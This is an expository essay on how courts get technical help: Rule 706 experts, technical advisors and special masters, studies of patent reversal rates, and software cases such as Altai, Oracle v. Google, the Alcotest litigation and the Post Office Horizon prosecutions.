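The fullest evidence on how courts use appointed experts in practice is more than thirty years old. It comes from *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Cecil and Willging sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and about half of those had done so just once. Cecil and Willging then interviewed 68 of the 86 by telephone, along with some judges who had never appointed one but held strong views.

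Hostility doesn't explain the low numbers, because 87% of the judges who answered the question thought such experts could help in at least some kinds of case. Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, and many gave more than one reason:

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Finding a suitable neutral expert is hard | 14 |
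| Paying the expert is hard | 14 |
| Judges notice the need too late | 13 |
| Judges don't know the procedure | 11 |

Lawyers seldom propose a neutral expert. The judge was the first to suggest one in 54 of 61 cases. Wiley, a law professor and California judge, thinks in *Taming Patent* (2003) that lawyers keep quiet because they want to control the case, and a neutral expert has influence but owes their client nothing. A judge who waits for the parties to propose an expert may therefore wait too long.

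Fifty-eight judges told Cecil and Willging whether the disputed issue was decided as the expert advised. It was in 51 cases, and it clearly went the other way in two. In the other five, the expert had only explained the technology, or the judge had combined the advice with other information. One judge said, "To appoint an expert is to decide the case."

The figures don't quite prove that. The judges were describing their own cases from memory, and an expert who is right ought to be on the winning side anyway. The judges also tended to appoint an expert when the parties' experts were deadlocked or one side had no credible expert, so almost any competent neutral expert would have been decisive. Of the 51 judges, 21 volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or not the most important one. Cecil and Willging also cite a 1991 experiment in which jurors gave a court-appointed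 expert no more weight than a party's expert. But they also describe a real case in which a court-appointed doctor examined a large number of workers who blamed their employer for their injuries. The jury agreed with the doctor about every worker, whether the doctor's opinion favored the worker or the employer.

Their findings also raise doubts about the D.C. Circuit's preference for an expert who can be cross-examined. Lawyers formally questioned the expert before trial in only about a quarter of the cases. Of 20 judges whose experts had testified at a trial or hearing, 15 said the expert was cross-examined, but none mentioned that it had troubled the expert. These may have been excellent witnesses, or lawyers may hesitate to attack someone the judge has chosen. Judges also often talked to the experts in private, usually with the parties' consent, so the line between an expert witness and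 a technical advisor was less clear than the rules suggest.

One of the judges described a more useful kind of help. In that judge's case, the plaintiffs feared that a planned school for children with multiple disabilities would stand on an earthquake fault. Outstanding experts on both sides contradicted each other, and the defendants had refused access for testing that might have settled the matter. The judge could have ruled against the plaintiffs for failing to prove their claim, but was reluctant to do so with children's safety at stake. After the trial, the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and the judge let construction go ahead. The expert's main contribution was knowing which tests to run, so nobody had to take a third opinion on trust. A neutral statistician could do something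 similar for the dispute over recent experience in the hiring case.

### Technical advisors

A technical advisor does much the same job as a law clerk, but for science. The advisor answers the judge's questions, usually in private. Judges can appoint advisors under their inherent authority, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1920.

Selya (1988), writing for the federal appeals court in Boston, set out the modern version of the role in *Reilly v. United States*. A Navy doctor's negligence had left a baby with severe brain damage, and the government admitted liability. The trial judge, Raymond Pettine, had to estimate 70 years of lost earnings and future care for a child with no work history. The family's experts disagreed on some points, and the government offered very little evidence. Pettine looked for an economist without telling the lawyers. The government found out only because one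 of its lawyers called an economist who had turned the judge down. Pettine met briefly with another economist twice and awarded about $11 million.

The appeals court upheld the appointment. Selya described an advisor as a "sounding board", someone who helps the judge learn the jargon and theory in the testimony and think through the technical problems. An advisor may not search for facts outside the case or advise on the law. An advisor also may not give evidence, so Rule 706 does not apply and the parties have no right to cross-examine the advisor. Selya called appointing an advisor a near-to-last resort and expected suitable cases to be "hen's-teeth rare".

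It is hard to keep an advisor inside those limits. In the trial court's decision in *Reilly v. United States*, Pettine had listed five things an advisor might do: translate technical language, set out what the parties disagree about, relate the disagreement to the wider science, give an opinion on the technical facts, and even run experiments. An advisor who translates jargon is teaching the judge, but one who gives an opinion on disputed facts is telling the judge which side is right, and the losing side never hears that opinion.

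Judge Wallace Tashima explained the danger in a dissent in *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. California* (2000). Judges also talk privately with their law clerks, but a judge knows more law than a clerk and can filter out bad advice. With a technical advisor, the judge is the one who knows less. The judge who most needs an advisor is therefore the least able to notice when the advisor is wrong, and there is no cross-examination to expose the mistake. Tashima added that in a small field the advisor may already have ties to one side. As Hartman and Krevans report, Tashima wanted judges to follow five safeguards:

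1. Choose a neutral advisor through a fair and open procedure.
2. Deal with any allegation of bias or lack of qualifications.
3. Define and limit the advisor's duties clearly.
4. Tell the advisor not to base advice on information from outside the record.
5. Disclose what the advice was, through a report or a record of the private conversations.

In *TechSearch v. Intel* (2002), the Federal Circuit turned these into guidance for patent cases. TechSearch owned a patent on a way for one processor to imitate another by adding extra bits to its ordinary instructions, which changed what they did during the imitation. TechSearch said Intel's P6 chips worked this way. The trial judge, William Orrick, wrote that he urgently needed help with microprocessor design and appointed Anthony Hearn as his advisor over TechSearch's objection. Wiley, who interviewed both men, reports that Orrick found Hearn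 through contacts at the RAND think tank and that the parties, who paid Hearn's fee, did not know this at the time.

As precautions, Orrick explained why he considered Hearn neutral, barred him from investigating the case or contacting witnesses, and required sworn statements from him at the start and end. Orrick then ruled for Intel without a trial. TechSearch complained that Hearn had really decided the facts. It also complained that he might have run experiments, because he had bought computer equipment and billed time for "research". Hearn never filed the final statement.

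The Federal Circuit did not find enough here to overturn the ruling. It reviewed the infringement question for itself and agreed with Orrick. All the P6's instructions are the same length, whether they first appeared in that chip or in an older one, so the chip never switches to longer instructions to imitate something. Judge Timothy Dyk accepted the result but suspected that Hearn had influenced Orrick's analysis too heavily.

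Orrick's answer was probably right, but Hearn wrote no report and the parties could not check what he had said. The appeal was a good safeguard in this case because the appeals judges owed Orrick's ruling no deference. They would normally defer much more to a judge's findings of fact after a trial, so a ruling based on bad advice could stand.

Private advice is quick because the judge can clear up a point as soon as it arises, without asking both sides for written arguments. But the parties' own experts, who are the most likely to catch a mistake, aren't there. Wiley describes a sensible compromise from Judge Ronald Whyte, in which the expert takes notes while the judge asks questions, and the parties then see the notes and can respond. Selya opposed requiring a written report in every case, arguing that judge and advisor need to speak freely. Notes would limit that freedom somewhat, but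 they would let the parties' experts correct an error before it reached the judgment.

| | Special master | Court-appointed expert | Technical advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The judge, after hearing from the parties | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | The judge, ideally through an open procedure |
| Who pays? | The parties | Usually the parties, in shares the judge sets | No rule says; the parties paid in *TechSearch* |
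| Can the parties hear and test the advice? | Yes, they argue before the master and can object to the report | Yes, they see the findings and can cross-examine | Usually not, unless the judge discloses it |
| What does the judge still decide? | Objections to the report, generally afresh | Everything, or the jury does | Everything, but with help that nobody else may have checked |

### Getting more out of the parties' own experts

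A judge can also keep the experts the parties have hired and change how they give evidence. English courts can order opposing experts to confer and then write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. In the hiring case, a joint statement would probably settle the arithmetic, so the hearing could deal with the dispute over recent experience.

Australian courts and tribunals did much to develop concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing", in which experts testify together. The judge leads a discussion in which they can answer and question one another directly. A statistician will often spot another statistician's evasion sooner than a lawyer would. Confident talkers still have an advantage, as Goldman warned of expert disputes generally, and the format suits a judge sitting alone better than a jury trial.

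In US patent cases, many judges hold a technology tutorial before they rule on claim construction. Each side explains the basic science, sometimes with animations, and the judge asks questions. The judge gains some working knowledge with little effort, and unlike an advisor's private lesson, the tutorial takes place in front of people who can object. But each side teaches the parts that help its case.

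There is little evidence on how well these methods work. Hazel Genn evaluated a pilot of concurrent evidence that began in Manchester's courts in 2010. She found that judges and experts generally liked it, but few cases had used it by the time of her evaluation. Their approval is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the judges reached more correct decisions.

Cecil and Willging's findings suggest that party experts can moderate their positions. About a third of the judges who had appointed an expert once had also used the threat of an appointment to encourage a settlement. Another judge, who had never appointed one, found that raising the idea led lawyers to settle or to tone down their expert's position. If the prospect of a neutral expert softens a party expert's position, some of the original disagreement was probably tactical. None of this helps when one side has no expert. Thirteen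 of the 45 judges who had made a single appointment did so because a party had offered no expert testimony, typically because it couldn't afford any.

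## Do expert help and technical training make patent decisions more accurate?

Judges who appoint neutral experts usually follow their advice, but that doesn't show the advice was right. Patent cases offer a rare chance to check. In 1996 the US Supreme Court gave the job of interpreting patent claims (claim construction) to judges rather than juries, and a judge has to read a claim as someone skilled in the field would. In *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?* (2001), Moore describes a patent for which that person was an engineer who knew integrated circuits. Few trial judges have any scientific training.

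If the loser appeals, the case goes to the Federal Circuit. For most of the period researchers have studied, that court decided claim construction without deferring to the trial judge, though in 2015 the Supreme Court told it to defer on underlying questions of fact. Researchers can therefore count how often a specialised court disagrees with trial judges, and check whether it disagrees less often with judges who have had expert help or training.

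### What a reversal shows

Moore, a law professor who later became a Federal Circuit judge, collected all 323 claim construction cases that the court decided between April 1996 and the end of 2000. The court held that trial judges had misread at least one term in 33% of the cases, and it overturned 27% of all the judgments because of these errors. Some of the terms were difficult, such as "memory selection second switch means", but judges also misread "between" and "when", where a science degree would not obviously have helped.

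The 33% covers only appealed cases, so it is not an error rate for all patent rulings. Of the roughly 25,000 patent cases that Semet (2019) examined in *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*, 92% had no appeal, or one that was dismissed or settled. If losing parties mostly appeal rulings that look wrong, appealed rulings are wrong more often than the rest. Economic theory suggests instead that parties settle the clear cases and fight over the close ones, where even a good judge will often be reversed. Moore adds that an appeal is cheap compared with a trial, so some losing parties will appeal with little hope of winning.

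The appeal judges can also be wrong. Moore describes two appeals over a patent that claimed a spectacle frame with "greater than 3% elasticity". In 1996 the Federal Circuit accepted a trial judge's ruling that a bent frame had to recover at least 3% of its shape. In 1997 it told another trial judge, who had read the phrase the same way, that the frame had to spring back completely. Both panels were unanimous and relied on the same patent documents, and one judge sat on both. The court later explained that the first appeal concerned only a temporary order before trial. Moore finds this unconvincing because the evidence about the meaning was identical. Even a trial judge with perfect technical advice could have been reversed in one of those appeals.

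Reversal rates are therefore most useful for comparing groups of judges who handle similar cases and face similar appeals. Few of the studies make that comparison.

### Did special masters help?

The main study of neutral help is Kesan and Ball's *A Study of the Role and Impact of Special Masters in Patent Cases* (2009), which the Federal Judicial Center requested. The Center's staff searched the court logs of 5,550 patent cases that ended in 2005 or 2006 for the phrase "special master" and found it in 116. In 27 of these, the judge never appointed one, and in four more, the master left no completed work on record. That left 85 cases with a record of a master's completed work.

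Kesan and Ball identified 44 masters. All but one were lawyers, and most specialised in patent or other intellectual property law. On average they had left law school more than thirty years earlier. Of the 37 whose undergraduate subject is known, 34 had studied engineering, computing, a science or another technical subject, but only eight masters had a technical graduate degree.

Masters worked on claim construction in 34 cases (40%) and on discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, in 27 (about a third). Fewer dealt with whether the patent was valid or the defendant had infringed it. Judges tended to appoint masters late. Half the cases had already run for at least 475 days when the master was appointed, longer than the average patent case lasts.

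The judges seem to have been satisfied with the masters' reports, adopting them unchanged in 22 cases, modifying them in five and rejecting them in one. But masters wrote reports in 59 cases, and the logs don't show what happened to the other 31. A high adoption rate could mean that the reports were excellent, or that judges found them too hard to check, as Hartman and Krevans feared. It is also hard to trace what a master contributed. Only 15 of the 56 appointment orders that Kesan and Ball could find described the records the master had to keep.

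To assess accuracy, Kesan and Ball turned to appeals, for which they counted 83 cases with a master. Because those cases tended to be long and complex, they compared them with patent cases that had lasted more than 1,000 days:

| | Cases appealed | Appeals that overturned the ruling at least in part | Reversals as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 cases with a master | 8 (10%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 83 (3.6%) |
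| 1,560 long patent cases | about 20% | about 40% | 183 of 1,560 (11.7%) |
| All patent cases filed 1995–2003 | about 10% | about 40% | about 4% |

The right-hand column shows that cases with a master ended in a reversal less than a third as often as long cases did. Kesan and Ball report that the difference is statistically significant and conclude that the masters' work appears "both useful and accurate".

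The reversal rate for the cases with a master is quite uncertain because it is based on only three reversals. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the data, runs from 0.8% to 10.2%, compared with about 10% to 13% for the long cases. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, provided that the two groups are comparable and the cases are independent of one another.

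Neither condition holds. Every case in the comparison group lasted more than 1,000 days, but about half the cases in the special masters sample ended sooner, and shorter cases are less likely to reach an appeal. If 41 of the 83 cases were long and all three reversals came from those 41, the reversal rate would be 7.3%, with an interval from 1.5% to 20%. That interval includes the 11.7% rate for long cases generally.

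Fifteen of the cases with a master also came from one batch of lawsuits, in which the same plaintiff sued a series of defendants and the same master advised. If these count as one case, and none of the reversals came from the batch, the upper end of the interval rises to 12.2%. The 11.7% reversal rate for long cases is also doubtful, because if parties appealed 20% of them and 40% of those appeals succeeded, the rate should be 8%. An underlying rate of 8% is consistent with the results for the 83 cases even without the other corrections.

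The apparent advantage of using a master comes entirely from fewer appeals. Appeals succeeded at about the same rate with or without a master, although the interval around the 38% figure runs from 9% to 76%, which is too wide to rule out a large difference in either direction. A party that has failed to persuade both a master and a judge may see little point in appealing. That would save everyone money, but it could happen whether or not the ruling was right.

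Only three appeals concerned an issue the master had worked on, so there is very little direct evidence about the masters' own work. The Federal Circuit overturned the trial court at least in part in two of the three. Masters helped with claim construction in 34 cases, and the Federal Circuit reviewed that ruling in one of them and found it partly wrong. Cases with masters were longer than usual but led to no more reversals than patent cases in general. This is mildly encouraging, but the study doesn't show that masters made the decisions more accurate.

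### Do judges improve with practice?

A judge might also gain working knowledge by handling patent cases. Schwartz (2008), in *Practice Makes Perfect?*, tested this with the claim construction rulings of 453 trial judges that went to the Federal Circuit between 1996 and mid-2007. Judges who learn from correction should do better after each appeal, but there was no such trend:

| Judge's earlier claim construction appeals | Cases | Overturned because of a claim construction error |
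|---|---|---|
| None | 453 | 29.6% |
| 1 | 197 | 27.4% |
| 2 | 106 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 56 | 28.6% |
| 4 | 30 | 50.0% |
| 5 or more | 72 | 27.8% |

The 50% comes from only 30 cases and may well be due to chance. The number of patent suits a judge had handled made little difference either. The rate was 26% for judges who had handled ten or fewer and 27% for those who had handled more than 150.

Schwartz considers three explanations: claim language often has no single correct meaning, trial judges can't or don't want to learn, and the Federal Circuit teaches them badly. The spectacle frames example fits the first and third. In 2009 Schwartz also compared trial judges with the specialised judges of the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that hears some patent disputes. Semet reports that Schwartz found the specialised judges no more accurate on claim construction.

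Results in this literature are hard to compare, partly because researchers count different things. In Schwartz's data, trial judges misread 32% of the disputed terms and made at least one mistake in 38% of cases, but the Federal Circuit overturned only 30% of cases because of such mistakes. *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions* (2016) observes that studies of the court focus mostly on their own results and discuss one another's only briefly.

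Simple reversal rates can also hide learning. If experienced judges tend to work in districts where the patents are unusually complex, their harder cases could offset their greater skill. Kesan and Ball (2011), in *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication*, tried to separate the two effects with a statistical model that accounted for differences between cases and districts. They studied suits filed between 1995 and 2003 and looked at other patent issues as well as claim construction.

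Patent experience did seem to help. The Federal Circuit overturned experienced judges less often, including on claim construction, where earlier researchers had found no effect. The most striking result in Semet's summary was on whether a defendant had infringed a patent, where the model put the chance of reversal at 45% for a judge with little patent experience and 15% for a judge with a great deal. General experience, measured in years on the bench, made no difference to accuracy. Patent experience also made judges somewhat faster. A judge who had handled 21 patent cases in the previous three years would finish a case about a month sooner than one who had handled a single case. Kesan and Ball call the argument for a specialised trial court "real but moderate", which seems fair given how much the results depend on the model.

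Congress then tried to build up this kind of experience. Under a ten-year pilot programme that began in September 2011, judges in 14 districts could volunteer to take patent cases, and their colleagues could pass patent cases on to them. Programme funding could pay for training and for law clerks with a scientific background. After five years, researchers at the Federal Judicial Center found that the volunteers finished cases 8% faster. But there was no significant difference between volunteers and other judges in how often the Federal Circuit fully upheld their rulings. The overall rate was about 72% of appealed rulings.

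Semet studied several hundred appeals from cases filed in those five years and found no fall in reversals for the pilot judges, even after adjusting for the legal issues, the stage of the case and the judge's experience. But the comparison was imperfect. The pilot judges chose to join the programme, and Delaware, the second-busiest district for patent cases, stayed out, so the comparison group included judges with a great deal of patent experience.

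Trial judges who had sat temporarily on the Federal Circuit did do better in some of Semet's tests. They may have learned some patent law there. Mark Lemley and Shawn Miller had earlier found a similar effect in claim construction and attributed it to personal connections with the appeal judges. If they are right, a judge's reversal rate can fall even if the judge's rulings do not improve.

Another study by Lemley and colleagues, which Semet also describes, suggests that a little experience may change how judges decide. Judges who made less than one final patent ruling every three years favoured patent owners on infringement more often than other judges did. Above that rate, further experience made no apparent difference. The study can't show which group was right, but it is consistent with judges learning most from their first few cases.

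### Does a science degree help?

W. Michael Schuster, a patent lawyer, looked for trial judges with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and found 28 among 617. Only eight of them had made claim construction rulings he could use, 19 in all. The Federal Circuit was no less likely to overturn these than the rulings in Schwartz's study.

Nineteen rulings are far too few to show whether a science degree affects how often judges are reversed. At the usual rate of about 30%, the court would overturn roughly six of them, but six reversals out of 19 would fit an underlying rate anywhere from 13% to 57%. A study of this size might easily miss the effect even if a science degree halved the reversal rate. Schuster points out that a degree may also help only with patents in the same field. A judge who studied mechanical engineering, for example, may be no better than a historian at reading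 a drug patent. Several European patent courts have technically qualified judges working beside legally trained ones, which Kumar thinks probably improves accuracy.

Technical training made no clear difference among the appeal judges either. When Moore wrote, four of the Federal Circuit's 12 active judges had technical backgrounds, and they were no more likely than their colleagues to reject a trial judge's reading of a claim. But this comparison doesn't show how often they were right.

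Expertise may even increase the influence of politics on a judge's decisions. Banks Miller and Brett Curry studied how Federal Circuit judges decided whether inventions were too obvious to deserve a patent. They counted a judge as an expert if the judge had a technical degree and had qualified to practise before the patent office. According to Semet, experts appointed by President Clinton found patents invalid for obviousness 55% of the time, compared with 25% for experts appointed by President Reagan. Among non-experts, political ideology had no significant effect. Experts may feel more confident about following their own views.

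### Easy cases and hard ones

The patent studies mostly treat training as something that either helps or doesn't. In a 2011 study of antitrust cases, which often depend on economic evidence, Michael Baye and Joshua Wright more usefully distinguished between simple and complex cases. Some of the judges had taken a course in basic economics. In simple cases, losing parties appealed the trained judges' decisions less often than those of untrained judges. In cases with complex economic evidence, the training had no detectable benefit. The trained judges had chosen to take the course, so they may already have differed from their colleagues, and a decision that nobody appeals can still be wrong. But the pattern is plausible, because a short course teaches the basics and a complex case may depend on a dispute between specialists about method.

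The measurable benefits in these studies come from knowledge close to the task. Kesan and Ball found evidence that repeated work on patent cases helps judges, and basic economics helps them in simple antitrust cases. No comparable benefit has appeared for a general science degree, but too few judges have one to rule out a benefit. In the hiring case, a short statistics course might therefore help a judge spot the gap within each kind of job, but it probably wouldn't help the judge choose between the experts' statistical models.

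## How have courts dealt with disputes about what software does?

Reversal rates show how often a higher court disagreed with a judge, but not how the judge came to understand the technology. The judgments in four long software disputes, three American and one British, describe what the court had to learn, who explained it and what anyone checked. In one of the four, the judge could write programs himself.

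### *Altai* and the court's own expert

Claude Arney, a programmer, left Computer Associates in January 1984 for a rival called Altai. He took with him the source code for ADAPTER, a component that let a scheduling program run on three IBM operating systems. At Altai he wrote a similar component, called OSCAR, and copied about 30% of its code from ADAPTER. Nobody else at Altai knew until Computer Associates sued in 1988. Altai then locked away Arney's copy of the ADAPTER code and had eight other programmers rewrite OSCAR without him.

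Altai admitted that the first version infringed copyright, and Judge George Pratt awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for it. The rewrite was harder to judge. It shared almost no lines with ADAPTER, but copyright can protect more than a work's literal text. Pratt had to work out what the "structure" of a program is, and whether Altai had kept any structure that belonged to Computer Associates.

In *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc* (Eastern District of New York, 1991), Judge Pratt expected a great deal of technical evidence from both sides, so he appointed Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as the court's own expert. Both companies consented, and both cross-examined Davis at length. Davis explained that a program is both the text programmers write and what the computer does when it runs that text. The parts of the text need not appear in the order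 in which the computer uses them. An earlier appeals court had treated a program's structure, sequence and organisation as one thing. Davis called this "exactly wrong technically", and Pratt adopted the criticism.

Davis also estimated how much each kind of similarity between the two programs should count:

| Part of the program | What it is | Davis's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The written instructions | 1,000 |
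| Parameter lists | The information that parts of the program pass to one another | 100 |
| Macros | Single instructions that set off a series of operations | 100 |
| List of services | What the program asks the operating system to do | 1 |
| Organisation chart | The overall layout | Nil |

Altai had rewritten the code, so the largest item added no points. Even if Altai had copied every parameter list and macro, they would have made up only 200 of the 1,201 points. Pratt's judgment does not explain these numbers, and one could fairly ask why code should count ten times as much as macros rather than five, though the difference would hardly have mattered in this case.

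Davis could not tell from the evidence whether Altai had copied the parameter lists and macros to any significant extent. He asked the parties' experts for more evidence, but they did not supply enough. Pratt could still decide the issue because Computer Associates had the burden of proof and had failed to meet it. Judges can often use the burden of proof this way when a technical question remains unanswered, though the fairness of the result depends on each side's chance to get the evidence.

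On appeal, Computer Associates argued that Pratt had relied too heavily on Davis's personal opinions about the facts and the law. The judges rejected this in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc* (Second Circuit, 1992), holding that Davis had explained the subject and Pratt had made the decision. In older copyright cases, an ordinary observer's impression decided whether one work had taken too much from another, without help from experts. The Second Circuit changed this rule for software, letting trial judges use experts because programs were likely to be "somewhat impenetrable by lay observers", including judges.

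The judges then set out a method for separating the protected parts of a program from the rest:

1. *Abstraction*: break the plaintiff's program into levels, from its overall purpose down to the individual lines of code.
2. *Filtration*: at each level, remove whatever copyright doesn't protect. This covers ideas, choices dictated by efficiency or by outside factors such as the hardware, and material in the public domain.
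3. *Comparison*: check whether the defendant copied anything that remains, and how important it is to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

Filtration divides the work fairly well between expert and judge. A programmer can say whether there was another efficient way to write some part of the program. If there wasn't, the judge decides whether copyright should protect that part, which is a question of law. Butler (1992), in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright*, objected that the ruling "fails to establish a coherent doctrine", and the judges admitted that the exact limits of protection were unclear. But the three steps at least give a judge who can't program a list of questions to ask a programmer.

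The one part of Pratt's ruling that the appeals court overturned had little to do with software. Pratt had dismissed a claim that Altai misused trade secrets. The appeals judges sent the claim back because he had not considered whether Altai should have realised what Arney had done.

### *Oracle v. Google* and the judge who could program

William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, had programmed for years as a hobby. In 2010 he received a case in which Oracle, the owner of the Java programming platform, accused Google of copying parts of Java into Android, its phone operating system. Both sides agreed that Google was free to use the Java language and had itself written at least 95% of Android, but they disagreed about the rest.

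Google had copied the *declarations* of thousands of Java functions, along with the way Java groups them. A declaration is the line that gives a function's name and the inputs it takes. For a function that picks the larger of two numbers, the declaration gives the name "max" and specifies two numbers as inputs. Google wrote its own code to pick the larger number, but kept the declarations so that programmers who already knew Java could write for Android without learning new names.

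During the first trial, in 2012, Oracle's lawyer argued that Google had saved time by copying rangeCheck, a nine-line function that checks whether a range fits inside a list. Alsup replied that he had known nothing about Java before the trial but had written code like rangeCheck at least a hundred times. A judge without that experience might have needed an expert to explain how trivial the function was. The jury still found that copying it was infringement, but Oracle got no damages for it.

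At the end of May 2012, Alsup held that copyright did not protect the declarations or their arrangement. He reasoned that Java's rules left only one way to declare a given function, and that the arrangement was a "method of operation", which the Copyright Act excludes. The Federal Circuit reversed him in 2014, disagreeing mainly about the law. It held that protection depended on the choices open to Java's creators when they first named and arranged the functions, and they had many. It did not matter that Google later had little choice if it wanted the same names to work.

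The case went on for another seven years. A second jury decided in 2016 that Google's copying was fair use, and the Federal Circuit overturned that verdict in 2018. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Google by six votes to two. The majority assumed, without deciding, that copyright covered the declarations, and held that copying them was fair use. The practical result was the same as under Alsup's 2012 ruling, but no court reinstated that ruling.

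The judge's programming experience probably made him harder to mislead and may have made his account of Java clearer, but there is little sign that it changed the final result. A judge who can write a function still has to decide whether copyright protection should depend on the author's choices or the copier's. However, a judge who had never programmed might have ruled differently in the first trial in 2012.

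Alsup did look for help in valuing a licence for the disputed technology. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (Northern District of California, 2011), he concluded that the jury needed an independent economist, and explained how he had chosen one under Rule 706, the rule on court-appointed experts. Oracle's economist had valued the licence at between $1.4 billion and $6.1 billion, while Google argued for zero, or about $100 million at most. The licence was hard to price because Google gave Android away, hoping to profit from advertising, and because the disputed technology was only a part of larger products.

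The two sides could not agree on a local candidate. When Alsup stopped requiring one, they proposed two people, and he appointed James Kearl of Brigham Young University. Each side would pay half of Kearl's bills and could cross-examine him at trial. A lawyer volunteered to represent Kearl without charge, so Kearl could stay out of the arguments over fees and duties. Alsup made clear that Kearl would testify to the jury and would not advise the judge privately.

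Keeping an expert neutral for years proved difficult. While *Oracle* was on appeal, Kearl testified for Samsung in a patent dispute with Apple. Samsung's phones ran Android, and Google had agreed to cover part of Samsung's defence, so Oracle asked Alsup to remove Kearl for bias. Alsup refused in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (Northern District of California, 2015), because Kearl had only valued features of Apple's products and had given no opinion on Android. He added that Oracle's own damages expert had needed three attempts to produce a usable study, and that Google had successfully challenged parts of the third. Google won in 2016, so the trial never reached damages. Kearl never gave a jury his opinion, despite years of work on the case, so it is impossible to say whether he would have helped.

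### *State v. Chun* and the code in a breath test

In New Jersey, driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more counts as drunk driving, and the police can prove the level with a breath test. Twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine the state had begun to use. The state's Supreme Court asked a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, to hear the evidence as special master and to consider appointing independent experts. According to *Alcotest breath machine* (2008), King decided he didn't need an independent expert to establish the facts, partly because the proceedings were close to criminal ones.

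Draeger, the machine's maker, refused to disclose the source code. King heard four months of testimony without it, and the evidence on accuracy came from black-box tests, which checked the machine's readings on samples of known alcohol content without examining how it produced them. In February 2007 King found the Alcotest generally reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the Supreme Court ordered King to hear evidence on the code.

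The New Jersey Supreme Court limited the review to whether the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests. Its order called for an independent software firm, but Draeger and the drivers could not agree on one, and King told the court that he was not well equipped to choose, so each side hired its own. The two firms reached different conclusions, and King heard ten more days of testimony.

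To follow their dispute, a judge had to know roughly how the machine worked. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, in which alcohol reacts to produce electricity. Two breaths give four readings. The machine reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.089 becomes 0.08. If the readings are too far apart, it asks for a third breath. *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (New Jersey Supreme Court, 2008) deals with these complaints about the code:

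| What the experts described | Possible effect | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| The program had room for four readings, but three breaths produce six | The machine could miss the lowest reading and report one that was too high | Ordered a correction to the software and a recalculation of past three-breath results |
| The program sometimes raised the fuel-cell reading to allow for the cell's age | An increase of up to 25% of the gap between the two methods | Accepted it, but required recalibration every six months instead of every year |
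| The infrared calculation gave more weight to the end of a breath | More emphasis on air from deep in the lungs | Accepted it as more accurate |
| Draeger had switched off the detection of catastrophic errors | The machine would probably freeze | Ordered the state to have it switched back on |
| The drivers' expert alleged thousands of programming errors | No proven effect on any result | Imposed no programming standard |

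Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, found the first fault, which programmers call a buffer overflow. Brian Shaffer, a Draeger programmer, admitted introducing it and supplied a formula for correcting old results. The correction was possible because the printouts still showed all six readings accurately.

Neither firm noticed the fuel-cell adjustment, which Shaffer revealed near the end of his testimony. The drivers argued that if two teams of specialists could read the code and miss this, the software might contain other hidden adjustments. The judges answered this reasonable worry with evidence from outside the code, which someone who can't read code can follow. The machine had measured known samples accurately. The fuel-cell reading was also sometimes higher than the infrared one, which would be odd if the software were always pushing it up towards the infrared figure.

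Several witnesses had trusted the Alcotest partly because it used two independent methods, and the adjustment weakened that argument. If the software moves one reading towards the other, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate, much as Goldman's second expert adds less evidence after following the first. The court accepted that the adjustment undercut Draeger's marketing but still found enough other evidence that the machine was reliable.

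Checking for another problem took only arithmetic. The software allowed readings to differ from their average by twice as much as the court thought acceptable. King had not considered this a problem for pending cases, but the Supreme Court disagreed and attached a worksheet for checking old results. In one of its examples, the four readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, with an average of 0.086. Each reading must lie within 0.005 or 5% of the average, whichever is wider, so the acceptable range is 0.081 to 0.091. The 0.080 reading falls outside that range, so the prosecution can't use the test as proof by itself. A range twice as wide would have included all four readings.

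Reading the code could not reveal every reason to doubt a result. In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court considered Alcotest machines that had been calibrated without a required temperature check. It accepted a special master's finding that skipping the check undermined the tests that followed. The error was a person's and not the software's. The state has since replaced the model, and drivers have challenged the new one too. In 2023 the court appointed another judge to hear that challenge, according to its *Notice and Order Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters*.

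### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

For years, British courts convicted people on evidence from an accounting system whose faults they had barely examined. The Post Office began installing the system, Horizon, in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu supplied and maintained it. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, generally had to make up any shortfall that Horizon showed. The Post Office sued some of those who didn't and prosecuted many others for theft or false accounting. Sophie Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of people caught up in wrongful cases at more than 900.

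Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Yorkshire, told the High Court that the Horizon accounting software had caused his shortfall of about £26,000. He had no lawyer or expert witness at the trial. In 2007 the judge found that the losses were real and ordered him to pay. Having to cover the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 left him bankrupt.

Seema Misra did have an expert when the Post Office prosecuted her in 2010 for stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Charles McLachlan, a computer specialist working for the defence, asked for records of Horizon's past faults but received much less than he wanted. He could tell the jury what might have caused the shortfall, but he couldn't show that any of it had happened. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. Shortly before the trial, a Fujitsu note had described a bug that caused errors in the accounts of dozens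 of branches, but the defence never saw the note. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant.

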